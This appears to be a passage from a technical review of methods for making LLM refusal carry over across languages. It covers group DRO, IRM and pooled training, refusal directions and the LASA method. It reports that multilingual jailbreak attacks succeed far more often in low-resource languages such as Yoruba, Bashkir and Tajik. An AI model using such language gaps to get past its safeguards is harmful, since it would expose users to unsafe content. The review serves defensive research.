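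Grouping examples by language alone may not be enough for refusal. If most of the Hindi examples are harmless, a model that answers everything will have a low average loss in Hindi. Putting harmful and harmless Hindi requests in separate groups would expose both this failure and over-refusal.

### What the guarantee covers

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the training languages. If a model is trained on Hindi and French, its average loss on any mix of the two cannot exceed its loss in the worse one. The guarantee does not extend to an unseen language such as Sinhala, because no mix of Hindi and French prompts produces Sinhala prompts.

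The earlier example of the harm feature and the wording cue shows the difference. The cue predicts well in training languages A and B but is usually wrong in the unseen language C. With squared loss, the predictors compare as follows.

| Predictor | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training: 0.37 × harm feature + 0.54 × cue | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.66 |
| Group DRO: 0.44 × harm feature + 0.44 × cue | 0.34 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
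| Harm feature alone: 0.6 × harm feature | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

B is the harder training language, so group DRO gives the predictor that is best for B alone. The two features are equally reliable in B, so the predictor weights them equally. It does better on C than the predictor from pooled training, but still does poorly. The features disagree on 74% of the prompts in C, which makes the score zero and leaves the model no basis for a decision, and both are wrong on another 18%.

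Gao, Ni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Domain Generalization for Language-Independent Automatic Speech Recognition* that if one language is inherently harder than the rest, group DRO produces the best model for that language, and the developer might as well discard the other data.

In the example, C corresponds to a weight of 8 on B and −7 on A. Group DRO excludes negative weights, whereas V-REx is designed for a wider set of distributions, including those with negative weights. On Colored MNIST, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a test accuracy of 22.3% for group DRO, about five points above pooled training and far below V-REx.

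Group DRO could still help in practice without a guarantee, but the evidence on unseen languages is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained speech recognizers on 15 languages and tested them on five others. The average error in identifying speech sounds was 61.4% with group DRO and 60.7% with pooled training. When they trained on only three Slavic languages and tested on Croatian, French and German, the gap widened, with errors of 67.8% for group DRO and 64.4% for pooled training. Group DRO also failed to protect Vietnamese, the weakest training language, where the error was 59.1%, compared with 52.3% under pooled training.

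Related methods have done better. In *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021) modified a method that trains models to adapt quickly to new languages, either to reduce the highest expected loss among the training languages or to keep each language's loss below a threshold. They report gains in both average and minimum performance on low-resource languages, including when the model saw no examples in the new language. *Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing with Worst-Case Aware Automated Curriculum Learning* (2022) reports that shifting training towards outlier languages improved grammatical analysis across 30 test languages, though the benefit depended on which languages were in the training set. One possible reason for these gains is that an unseen language may have more in common with the neglected training languages than with the dominant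 ones.

### Translation and creoles

No published study appears to have trained refusal with group DRO over languages, so the evidence has to come from other tasks. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (Zhou, Levy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one weakness of group DRO with two imaginary models. One has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 in three languages, and the other has a loss of 1.0 in all three. Group DRO selects the second because 1.0 is less than 1.1, although its loss is ten times higher in two of the languages. In refusal training, such a choice could mean many more unsafe answers in two languages for a slight improvement in the third.

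Their remedy limits how far the weights can move from each language's share of the data. With equal shares and a limit of 0.1 on their measure of distance, the objective is 0.64 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, which reverses the choice. They also resample the data before each pass instead of scaling individual updates, because translation networks are sensitive to their size. The table shows average BLEU scores for German, French, Tamil and Turkish. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so higher is better.

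| Method | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, original proportions | 23.99 | 19.87 |
| Pooled training, smaller languages oversampled | 24.76 | 20.29 |
| Group DRO | 23.38 | 19.01 |
| Limited weights | 24.57 | 19.99 |
| Limited weights and resampling | 25.06 | 20.72 |

Plain group DRO had the lowest average in both directions. For translation from Turkish, the language with the least data, it scored the same as oversampling (21.89), but for German it scored 2.5 points lower. Limiting the weights recovered most of the loss, but only the combination with resampling beat pooled training with oversampling.

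The amount of data was also a poor guide to which languages needed more weight. In another dataset, Korean had the most data but kept a high loss and weight throughout training, while Hindi had little data but soon needed less weight. The same may be true of refusal, since Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer harmful prompts in Japanese than in Hebrew.

Group DRO did not beat pooled training in a test on creoles, which look like a more favourable case for it because a creole takes words and grammar from several source languages and so comes closer to being a mixture of them. In *On Language Models for Creoles*, Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Haitian Creole, each together with its source languages. They grouped sentences by language and ran two controls, one with all the sentences in a single group and one with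 four random groups. For Nigerian Pidgin, the model predicted 63.8% of missing words correctly after pooled training, compared with 60.4% with language groups, 61.0% with a single group and 60.4% with random groups. Group DRO still did not come out ahead with smaller models or with a parameter penalty up to 30 times stronger.

The single-group result casts doubt on this comparison. With only one group, the weight is always 1, so group DRO has the same objective as pooled training. The gap of almost three points must come from some other difference in the training procedure. When Lent and colleagues trained on Nigerian Pidgin sentences alone, the gap grew to more than nine points. Random groups did just as well as language groups, which is good evidence that grouping by language brought no benefit. The experiment is weak evidence that group DRO does harm. A refusal experiment would need the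 same single-group control.

### Why losses are not comparable across languages

Group DRO treats the language with the highest loss as the one the model serves worst. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails in speech recognition. Its models use the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, the negative log of the correct transcript's total probability across all possible alignments with the recording. This loss tends to be higher for longer recordings. The Spanish recordings were often long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the models recognized best.

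Languages also differ in their irreducible loss, the part that training cannot remove. A language with a high irreducible loss keeps gaining weight, like the language stuck at 0.9 in the earlier example, until the others receive almost no training.

CTC-DRO addresses both problems. Each batch contains about 50 seconds of recordings from one language, and the weights depend on the batch's total loss, so longer recordings don't give a language extra weight. It also changes the multiplier from exp(η × loss) to exp(η × loss/(q + α)), where q is the language's current weight and α is a constant. A language with a large weight therefore gains less from the same loss. If the losses stayed at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and α were 0.1, small updates would bring the weights to about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.88, whereas under the ordinary rule they would approach 0, 0 and 1.

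Bartelds and colleagues compared the methods in 14 settings, covering different models, languages and amounts of data. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the worst language's error in seven settings and the average error in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error in every setting and the average error in 13. In one setting, the error in Cantonese was 66.9% with ordinary training, 105.4% with group DRO and 48.1% with CTC-DRO. (The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert extra characters.) In a set of languages where Japanese was the weakest, removing the matched lengths from CTC-DRO raised the worst language's error from 57.5% to 84.6%, and removing the smoothing instead raised it to 102.1%. All the test languages were also in the training data, so these results don't show whether CTC-DRO helps with unseen languages.

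Refusal losses have similar problems. Adding up the loss over all the tokens in an answer makes a language look worse if its example refusals are longer. Averaging over tokens can make a language look better if the model's vocabulary splits its words into many pieces. Suppose a word is one token in English and six in Amharic, and the model gives the whole word a probability of 3% in both languages. The total loss is 3.5 in both, but the average per token is 3.5 in English and only 0.58 in Amharic. Bartelds and colleagues found that dividing the loss by length was not enough to make languages comparable in speech recognition either.

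Even a perfect correction for length would leave the problem, noted earlier, that the loss also reflects how fluently the model writes. Suppose that a refusal has 100 tokens and that the first one settles whether the model refuses:

- In Hindi, the model gives the refusing token a probability of only 5% but writes fluently, with a loss of 0.1 on each remaining token. The average loss is 0.13.
- In Amharic, it gives the refusing token a probability of 95% but writes poorly, with a loss of 0.3 on each remaining token. The average loss is 0.30.

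Group DRO would give more weight to Amharic, where the model already refuses, and neglect Hindi, where it usually does not. The DPO loss starts at −log σ(0) = 0.69 in every language because the model still matches its frozen copy, so the initial loss does not show which language is weakest.

A developer could avoid much of this by basing the weights on behaviour. The weight update needs only one number per language, so it could use attack success and over-refusal rates measured on separate prompts, while the model still trains on the usual loss. The developer would have to generate and judge answers in every language during training, and the judge would have to be equally reliable in all of them. If it wrongly labelled unsafe Telugu replies as refusals, the weight of Telugu would fall when it should rise.

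## The view that ordinary pooled training does as well

Supporters of pooled training accept that it can teach a model misleading cues, but they doubt that IRM, V-REx or group DRO would do better in practice. They cite proofs that IRM fails under fairly ordinary conditions, and benchmarks in which well-tuned pooled training matches the specialised methods. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns image classifiers, so it applies to refusal only by analogy.

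### When misleading cues outnumber languages

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analyse IRM in a simple model of where the data come from. Applied to refusal, the model generates each prompt in three steps:

1. Draw the correct action y, which is +1 for refusing and −1 for answering, with the same probabilities in every language.
2. Draw the stable features from a normal distribution with mean y × μ, and the cues from a normal distribution with mean y × μₗ. Here μ is the same in every language, while μₗ depends on the language l.
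3. Combine the features and cues into a prompt in a way that loses no information.

They assume unlimited data in every training language, so any failure comes from the objective and not from a shortage of examples.

Suppose step 3 and the learned representation are both linear, with E training languages and d cue dimensions. If E > d, then except in degenerate cases, no useful solution to the exact IRM problem uses the cues. If E ≤ d and the vectors μₗ are linearly independent, some solution that uses the cues meets all of IRM's conditions and has a lower training loss than the best predictor that does not use them, so IRM selects a predictor that uses the cues.

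This happens because a combination of cues can stay the same across languages even when each cue varies. Suppose there are two cues, bluntness and slang, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives their averages for harmful prompts, and the averages for harmless prompts have the opposite signs.

| Language | Bluntness | Slang | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (training) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
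| Hindi (training) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Sinhala (unseen) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

IRM would reject either cue alone, but it accepts their sum, which is equally informative in French and Hindi. If the harm feature averages 0.8 in every language, also with a standard deviation of 1, using it alone gives the correct action 79% of the time. Adding the sum raises this to 88% in French and Hindi but lowers it to 32% in Sinhala. A third training language in which both cues averaged 0.2 would expose the problem, because no combination of the two cues is equally informative in all three.

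Each language after the first removes one dimension from the combinations that can pass, so with 100 cue dimensions and 20 languages, 81 remain. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues gave a similar threshold but did not show what happens below it.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, which include language models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look invariant in training and still behave like one from pooled training elsewhere. They construct such a predictor by defining a region around the typical cue values of each training language. The representation contains only the stable features inside these regions, but outside them it also contains the cues, and the classifier uses these exactly as one from pooled training would.

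Almost all training prompts fall inside the regions, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. For one choice of region size, the share of training prompts outside the regions is at most exp(−d/8), where d is the number of cue dimensions. With 100 dimensions, this bound is about four in a million. Prompts from a distant language fall outside the regions. With ten training languages and the same region size, if an unseen language's cue averages lie about 4.4 standard deviations per cue from those of every training language, the predictor matches pooled training on more than 99.9% of that language's prompts. If the cues also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of the language's prompts.

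The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRMv1 objective, but it doesn't show that training would find it. A gap of 4.4 standard deviations is also large, but cues tied to script or vocabulary could plausibly differ that much. The problem goes away if the training languages cover the whole range of cues, but then, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, pooled training or group DRO should do just as well.

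### How IRMv1 can rely on a cue more than pooled training does

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even with one cue, two training environments and unlimited data. Their example has the same form as the earlier one with languages A, B and C, but different reliabilities. Suppose the harm feature is right 90% of the time in every language, while the wording cue is right 80% of the time in A, 75% in B and 10% in C.

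We can describe each relevant predictor with two numbers, s and t. When the harm feature and the cue indicate the same action, the predictor gives that action a score of s. When they indicate different actions, it gives a score of t to the action indicated by the harm feature. A predictor that ignores the cue has s = t.

With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in a language when the average squared score equals the average of score × correct action. If the cue is right with probability r, the condition is

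s²(0.1 + 0.8r) + t²(0.9 − 0.8r) = s(r − 0.1) + t(0.9 − r)

For this to hold in two languages with different values of r, the terms containing r must balance, and so must the remaining terms:

0.8(s² − t²) = s − t

0.1s² + 0.9t² = 0.9t − 0.1s

The first equation holds only if s = t or s + t = 1.25. Combined with the second equation, this gives four solutions. In two of them, s and t are both 0 or both 0.8, so the predictor ignores the cue. In the other two, s and t are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. These predictors use the cue but incur no penalty in any language, whatever the value of r.

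| Predictor | s | t | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Harm feature alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

IRMv1 selects the second row because that solution has the lowest training loss of the four. (Kamath and colleagues use half the squared error and give 0.28 for pooled training in C. Their own predictor gives 0.30, or 0.61 on the scale used here.) As λ grows, the predictor moves from the first row to the second, so a stronger penalty makes it depend more on the cue.

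The two-level form of IRM would reject this predictor. In language A, the predictor's score is slightly too high when the features agree (0.956, compared with a best score of 0.946) and too low when they disagree (0.294, compared with 0.385). A single multiplier cannot correct both errors, so IRMv1 does not detect them.

Adding languages that resemble the first two does not help. IRMv1 would select the same predictor however many languages were added, as long as the cue was right more than 72% of the time in each. It would switch to the harm feature only if the cue's average reliability across the training languages fell to between 29% and 71%.

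All three predictors follow the harm feature when the two features disagree, so they make the same decisions and are right 90% of the time in C. They differ in confidence, which matters for a language model because it usually samples its answers. In C, the features disagree on 82% of prompts. If we read the scores as probabilities, the model would follow the harm feature on those prompts 90% of the time when trained on that feature alone, 72% after pooled training and 65% with IRMv1.

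Exact IRM can also fail when data are limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which it works and shifted each reliability by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The only predictor that then met the single-multiplier conditions exactly gave every input a score of zero. For a cue that is right 75% of the time, reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 7,500 prompts, far more than MultiJail's 315 per language. IRMv1 with a moderate λ is less fragile because it tolerates small violations of the conditions, but there is no established way to choose λ.

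### How many languages would be enough?

A model such as Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If each number carried a separate cue, the linear theorem would require 4,097 training languages, but even a broad safety dataset covers only tens.

But the number of languages the theorem requires depends on the dimensions of the cues, not the dimensions of the hidden state. If only five independent cues predict the correct action and vary between languages, six suitable languages are enough. If there are several hundred such cues, no realistic dataset will have enough languages. The number for refusal is unknown, so comparing the number of languages with the size of the hidden state cannot show whether IRM could work.

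In the newest theoretical work, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues argue that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. They derive a similar sufficient condition for linear models but note that fewer environments can suffice when the misleading variation has few dimensions. They measure diversity with a quantity γ, which is larger when the cues behave more differently across environments. In one of their models, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/(Eγ²), where E is the number of environments. Doubling the number of languages would halve the examples needed in each, while halving γ would quadruple them. If the cues behave identically in every language, as they may in translated datasets, no amount of data is enough.

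They also propose a simple way to estimate how diverse the environments are. For each internal feature of a model, they measure its correlation with the correct answer in each environment and take the difference between the highest and lowest values. The median of these differences is the estimate. On the Waterbirds images, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42 in a version with a weaker background bias, and IRM's accuracy on the worst group rose from 74% to 86%. A developer could calculate the same figure from refusal data before deciding whether to try an invariance penalty.

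Having too few languages would not show that pooled training is safe, because pooled training would use the cues as well. Having enough languages would not guarantee that IRM works either, because the linear theorem does not cover full training of a language model. The theorem applies more closely to a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states.

### DomainBed

The best-known evidence for pooled training comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and tuning, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common set of tests called DomainBed. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each containing several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out each environment in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the one held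 out. For each algorithm and held-out environment they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They chose among the 20 settings in three ways. Training-environment validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on new examples from the training environments. Leave-one-out validation holds back each training environment in turn and picks the settings that work best on the ones held back. The third, which they call the oracle, uses examples from the test environment. They do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, because a developer would not have those examples.

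The table gives test accuracy in percent. The averages without Colored MNIST are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Choice of settings | Datasets | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | All seven | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Training environments | Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Training environments | Other six | 69.5 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| Leave one out | All seven | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
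| Leave one out | Colored MNIST | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Leave one out | Other six | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| Oracle | All seven | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Oracle | Colored MNIST | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| Oracle | Other six | 70.7 | 69.0 | 69.6 |

When models are selected using validation data from the training environments, pooled training beats both IRM and group DRO on average. Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 5.5 points below pooled training and group DRO 7.5 points below. When models are selected using test data (the oracle), IRM moves narrowly ahead of pooled training, but only because of Colored MNIST. These Colored MNIST scores average over hiding each environment in turn, so they are not comparable with the earlier table.

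The reversal on Colored MNIST occurs because λ is hard to choose without test data. Validation on the training environments favours settings with little or no effective penalty, which make IRM behave like pooled training. IRMv1's original success on Colored MNIST depended on access to the test environment. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose its hyperparameters using test accuracy but set those for pooled training arbitrarily.

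A developer training refusal would have the same problem, because safety tests that cover only the training languages tend to favour settings that exploit accidental features of those languages. Leave-one-out validation is the natural remedy, since it tests each candidate on a language left out of its training. It did poorly on Colored MNIST, but that dataset has only three environments. Holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves one for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare. A developer with 20 training languages would not have this difficulty. The method still assumes that the unseen languages resemble the held-out ones, which is doubtful if a developer holds out Italian to predict behaviour in Sinhala.

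In DomainBed, the pooled-training baseline beat the published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with. They attribute this mainly to ordinary good practice, namely a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping and altering colours. They describe such changes as a way of removing features, because a network cannot rely on something that changes at random. For refusal, a developer could rewrite blunt prompts politely and vice versa, so that tone no longer predicts the correct action. Pooled training would then do little to make the model rely on tone, but the developer would have to know about the cue in advance.

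### Whether the tests were fair to IRM

IRM targets cues whose relation to the answer changes, and most DomainBed datasets may not contain any. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that, except in Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to measure these two kinds of change, which it calls diversity shift and correlation shift. Diversity shift is the extent to which the training and test data each have features that the other lacks, such as the brushstrokes of a painting when all the training images are photographs. Correlation shift is the extent to which features found in both relate differently to the label.

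They found that diversity shift dominates three of the DomainBed datasets and a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Correlation shift dominates Colored MNIST, a modified version of the CelebA faces, and NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. The table compares test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Average of four diversity-shift datasets | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
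| Pooled training | 70.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| V-REx | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | 68.9 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |

The defence of IRM is therefore only partly right. IRM was twice as accurate as pooled training on Colored MNIST, where the misleading cue reverses. On the two more realistic datasets with correlation shift, no method did much better than pooled training, and IRM did slightly worse on CelebA. Ye and colleagues also used test-environment data to choose settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA.

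A new language brings diversity shift in its script and vocabulary. It may also bring correlation shift, if a cue such as slang is related to harm differently than in the training languages. The DomainBed averages are a fair guide to refusal only if diversity shift is the main problem.

Another defence is that the problem lies in how developers optimize IRMv1. A penalty enforces its conditions fully only as λ grows without limit, and a very large λ makes training unstable. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, observed that the network often produced a score of zero for every input. They replaced the plain penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a separate multiplier for each environment's condition and adjusts it during training while the violation persists. This enforces the conditions with only a moderate penalty.

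On Colored MNIST, the change raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 23% to 66%, compared with 10% for pooled training and 74% for a network trained on data where colour was uninformative. In a version where the digit was a better guide to the label, accuracy rose from 52% to 91%, compared with 80% for pooled training. Poor optimization therefore accounts for some of IRM's failures, but on VLCS and Terra Incognita, two DomainBed datasets, the improved method did not significantly outperform pooled training.

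Huh and Baidya also criticise IRMv1 itself, and propose instead that the average of score × correct action should be the same in every environment. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, this average is s(r − 0.1) + t(0.9 − r), which is independent of r only if s = t, so the new condition rejects the false solution that IRMv1 accepts. However, it requires the share of harmful requests and the distribution of the stable features to be the same in every language. A translated dataset would meet this requirement, but its cues may not vary between languages.

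### The comparison since 2025

Pooled training remains the standard baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes it as hard to beat. The paper cites similar findings on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, and in federated learning, where the data stay with separate owners. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses DomainBed's result and the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift as reference points.

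Where a strong shortcut is known to exist, the special objectives still outperform ordinary pooled training. Zhou, Li and colleagues compared the methods on CelebA and Waterbirds in 2026, measuring accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Pooled training (%) | IRM (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Strong | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| CelebA | Weak | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Waterbirds | Strong | 68 | 74 | 79 |
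| Waterbirds | Weak | 84 | 86 | 87 |

Weakening the shortcut in the data improved pooled training more than switching to either special objective did, and the methods then differed little. Both datasets suit group DRO because researchers know which feature is misleading, whereas with refusal a developer usually knows only the language of each prompt.

The largest recent re-evaluation supports pooled training less than its summary suggests. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound, text or machine vibrations. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over pooled training and that no method is consistently best. But three of the eight specialized methods had a higher mean accuracy than pooled training in all ten settings with several training environments.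 The best method's lead ranged from one point in judging sentiment to eight in diagnosing faulty motors. The study did not include IRM or group DRO, and most of the methods it tested exploit having several kinds of input, so it provides little evidence about invariance penalties for text.

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) kept the pooled objective but used stronger pretrained weights, chose the training length automatically and averaged the network's parameters during training. Average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.9% with a ResNet-50 and from 61.1% to 78.6% with a vision transformer. These gains are far larger than the differences of a point or so between objectives in DomainBed, although the comparison does not include IRM or group DRO.

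Much of the improvement seems to come from preserving what the network learned in pretraining. With the vision transformer, a term that keeps the features close to the pretrained network's was enough alone to raise pooled training from 61.1% to 73.7%. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) pursues the same aim by choosing which parameters to update. Teterwak and colleagues explain that the pretraining data may resemble the unseen environment more closely than the fine-tuning data do. This is plausible for refusal too, since pretraining usually includes some text in the unseen language. Neuwinger and colleagues also used no invariance penalty when they found gains in languages left out of safety training.

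## The view that meaning shared inside the model does the work

A French request and its Hindi translation are different strings of tokens, but a multilingual model may represent them almost identically after a few layers. A refusal learned in French would then also apply in Hindi, without any Hindi safety data. On the shared-meaning view, this is the main reason refusal carries over between languages. Pretraining builds the mapping from language to meaning, and safety training attaches refusal to certain meanings. Refusal then spreads to every language where the mapping holds, so the number of languages in safety training is secondary.

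A simple model shows what this requires. Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Suppose that at some layer the hidden state for intent z in language l is

h = s(z) + c(l)

where s(z) depends only on the meaning and c(l) only on the language. Suppose also that the model refuses when w·h, a weighted sum of these numbers, exceeds a threshold. Switching from English to an unseen language u then changes the score of every prompt by

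w·(c(u) − c(English))

This change is zero if w is at right angles to the difference between the two languages. English data alone can produce such a w if training uses only the directions in which English prompts differ from one another and languages differ in other directions. One training language would then be enough. But if the model processes u poorly, s(z) itself becomes weaker or distorted, and harmful prompts may no longer reach the threshold.

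### Where translations meet inside the model

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for the layer at which meaning matters more than language. They gave models the same queries in several languages and sorted the hidden states at each layer in two ways, once by language and once by query. They then measured how well each sorting fitted. For one hidden state, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

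(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. Scores near 1 indicate tight, separate groups, and scores near or below 0 indicate overlapping groups.

The hidden states clustered by language in the early layers, by query in the middle layers, and by language again near the output. In the middle layers, an English question about bomb-making lay close to its Swahili and Bengali translations. Yang and colleagues define the semantic bottleneck as the layer where the query score exceeds the language score by the most. It is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and it lies between 44% and 68% of the way through all seven models they measured. The pattern stayed the same when they used other translation software.

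This arrangement eases one difficulty in applying invariance to language models, which is that the decision to refuse should not depend on the language but the wording of the refusal must. A model can make the decision in the middle layers and restore the language later. However, clustering by query shows only that the model treats two prompts as being about the same thing, not that it identifies the request as harmful or that its refusals depend on the layer where the clustering appears.

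### Refusal directions

More direct evidence comes from research on refusal itself. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average hidden state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these directions in 14 languages and found that the English direction governs refusal in the other languages too. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai work about as well. When they strengthened the English direction in Gemma-2-9B, the share of harmful prompts it answered fell to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The directions are also roughly parallel across languages, as the simple model predicts.

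The result is narrower than the word "universal" suggests, because Wang and colleagues calculated each direction only from harmful prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse. Parallel directions therefore show that refusals look similar inside the model across languages, but they do not show that the model recognizes harm equally often in each language. Llama-3.1-8B answered 2% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Japanese and 83% in Yoruba.

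The models also separated harmful and harmless prompts less well outside English. In Llama, the silhouette score for this separation was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba. In Gemma the gap was much smaller. The score predicts behaviour poorly, though, because Llama separated the prompts better in Yoruba than in German, even though it answered only 3.5% of the harmful prompts in German.

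Refusal also involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of vague requests and of tasks the model cannot perform. The cosine similarity between the directions for these kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features, and found that many kinds of refusal shared a core of features. Each kind also had features specific to its style or subject. Despite these differences, strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

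Joad and colleagues did not compare languages, but their findings suggest a limit to those of Wang and colleagues. The shared core may carry over to a new language while the features for a particular subject do not. A model could then refuse requests about weapons in Sinhala but comply with requests about fraud. Their findings also mean that if attacks succeed less often after refusal is strengthened, this is weak evidence of understanding, because the model may be refusing more requests of every kind.

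### Languages where the mapping is weak

Yoruba was the only language in the 14-language study with very few digital resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and controlled refusal in other languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary".

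Strengthening the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful prompts the model answered to 1% in Belarusian and to just over 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir, but Bashkir prompts seldom trigger refusal without this intervention. A direction calculated from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses may contain little information about refusal.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, present the strongest evidence against the shared-meaning view. They measured how much of the English refusal direction survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If r is the English direction and rₗ the direction in language l, the retained share is

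(r·rₗ) / (r·r)

This figure is 100% for a language that behaves exactly like English. It was below 10% in nearly every combination of language and model, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, where the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was only 0.59 times as large as in English. Native speakers had also rewritten the prompts to suit local culture, but these versions gave nearly the same directions as literal translations. Most of the signal was therefore lost through the change of language, not of cultural setting.

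Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models have no universal representation of harm, at least for these languages, but a low retained share does not prove that the information is missing. Their main figures come from layer 16 of every model, while the semantic bottleneck of Qwen2.5-7B is at layer 19. They also use English as the only reference, so their results don't show how much of the signal a well-protected language such as French would retain. Swahili retained about −1% in Qwen2.5, yet a classifier trained on other languages could still detect harmful Swahili prompts in that model family.

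### Attaching safety to the semantic bottleneck

That classifier is part of LASA, or language-agnostic semantic alignment, the training method that Yang and colleagues built on the bottleneck. It has three stages:

1. Find the bottleneck layer from the silhouette scores.
2. Freeze the model and train a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts, using only the hidden states at that layer. The classifier is less than 1% of the size of the model.
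3. Train the model to take account of the classifier's verdict when it answers. If the classifier marks a prompt as harmful, LASA adds a sentence before the reply, telling the model to refuse safely in the user's language.

The third stage uses KTO, a relative of DPO that trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of on pairs of answers. The classifier determines whether the model should refuse, and the model mainly learns to carry that out, so LASA is closer to a safety filter inside the model than to ordinary refusal training.

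Yang and colleagues trained on English, Chinese and Korean and tested on those three and seven other languages. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in the seven unseen languages. HarmBench is a second set of harmful prompts, which the researchers translated. ORPO is another method that learns from pairs of answers. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Method | MultiJail, Swahili (%) | MultiJail, other six (%) | HarmBench, Swahili (%) | HarmBench, other six (%) |
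|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56 | 9.5 | 86 | 21.5 |
| SFT | 51 | 3.7 | 67 | 5.2 |
| KTO | 57 | 3.3 | 73 | 9.2 |
| ORPO | 45 | 2.7 | 56 | 3.0 |
| LASA | 13 | 1.8 | 25 | 5.0 |

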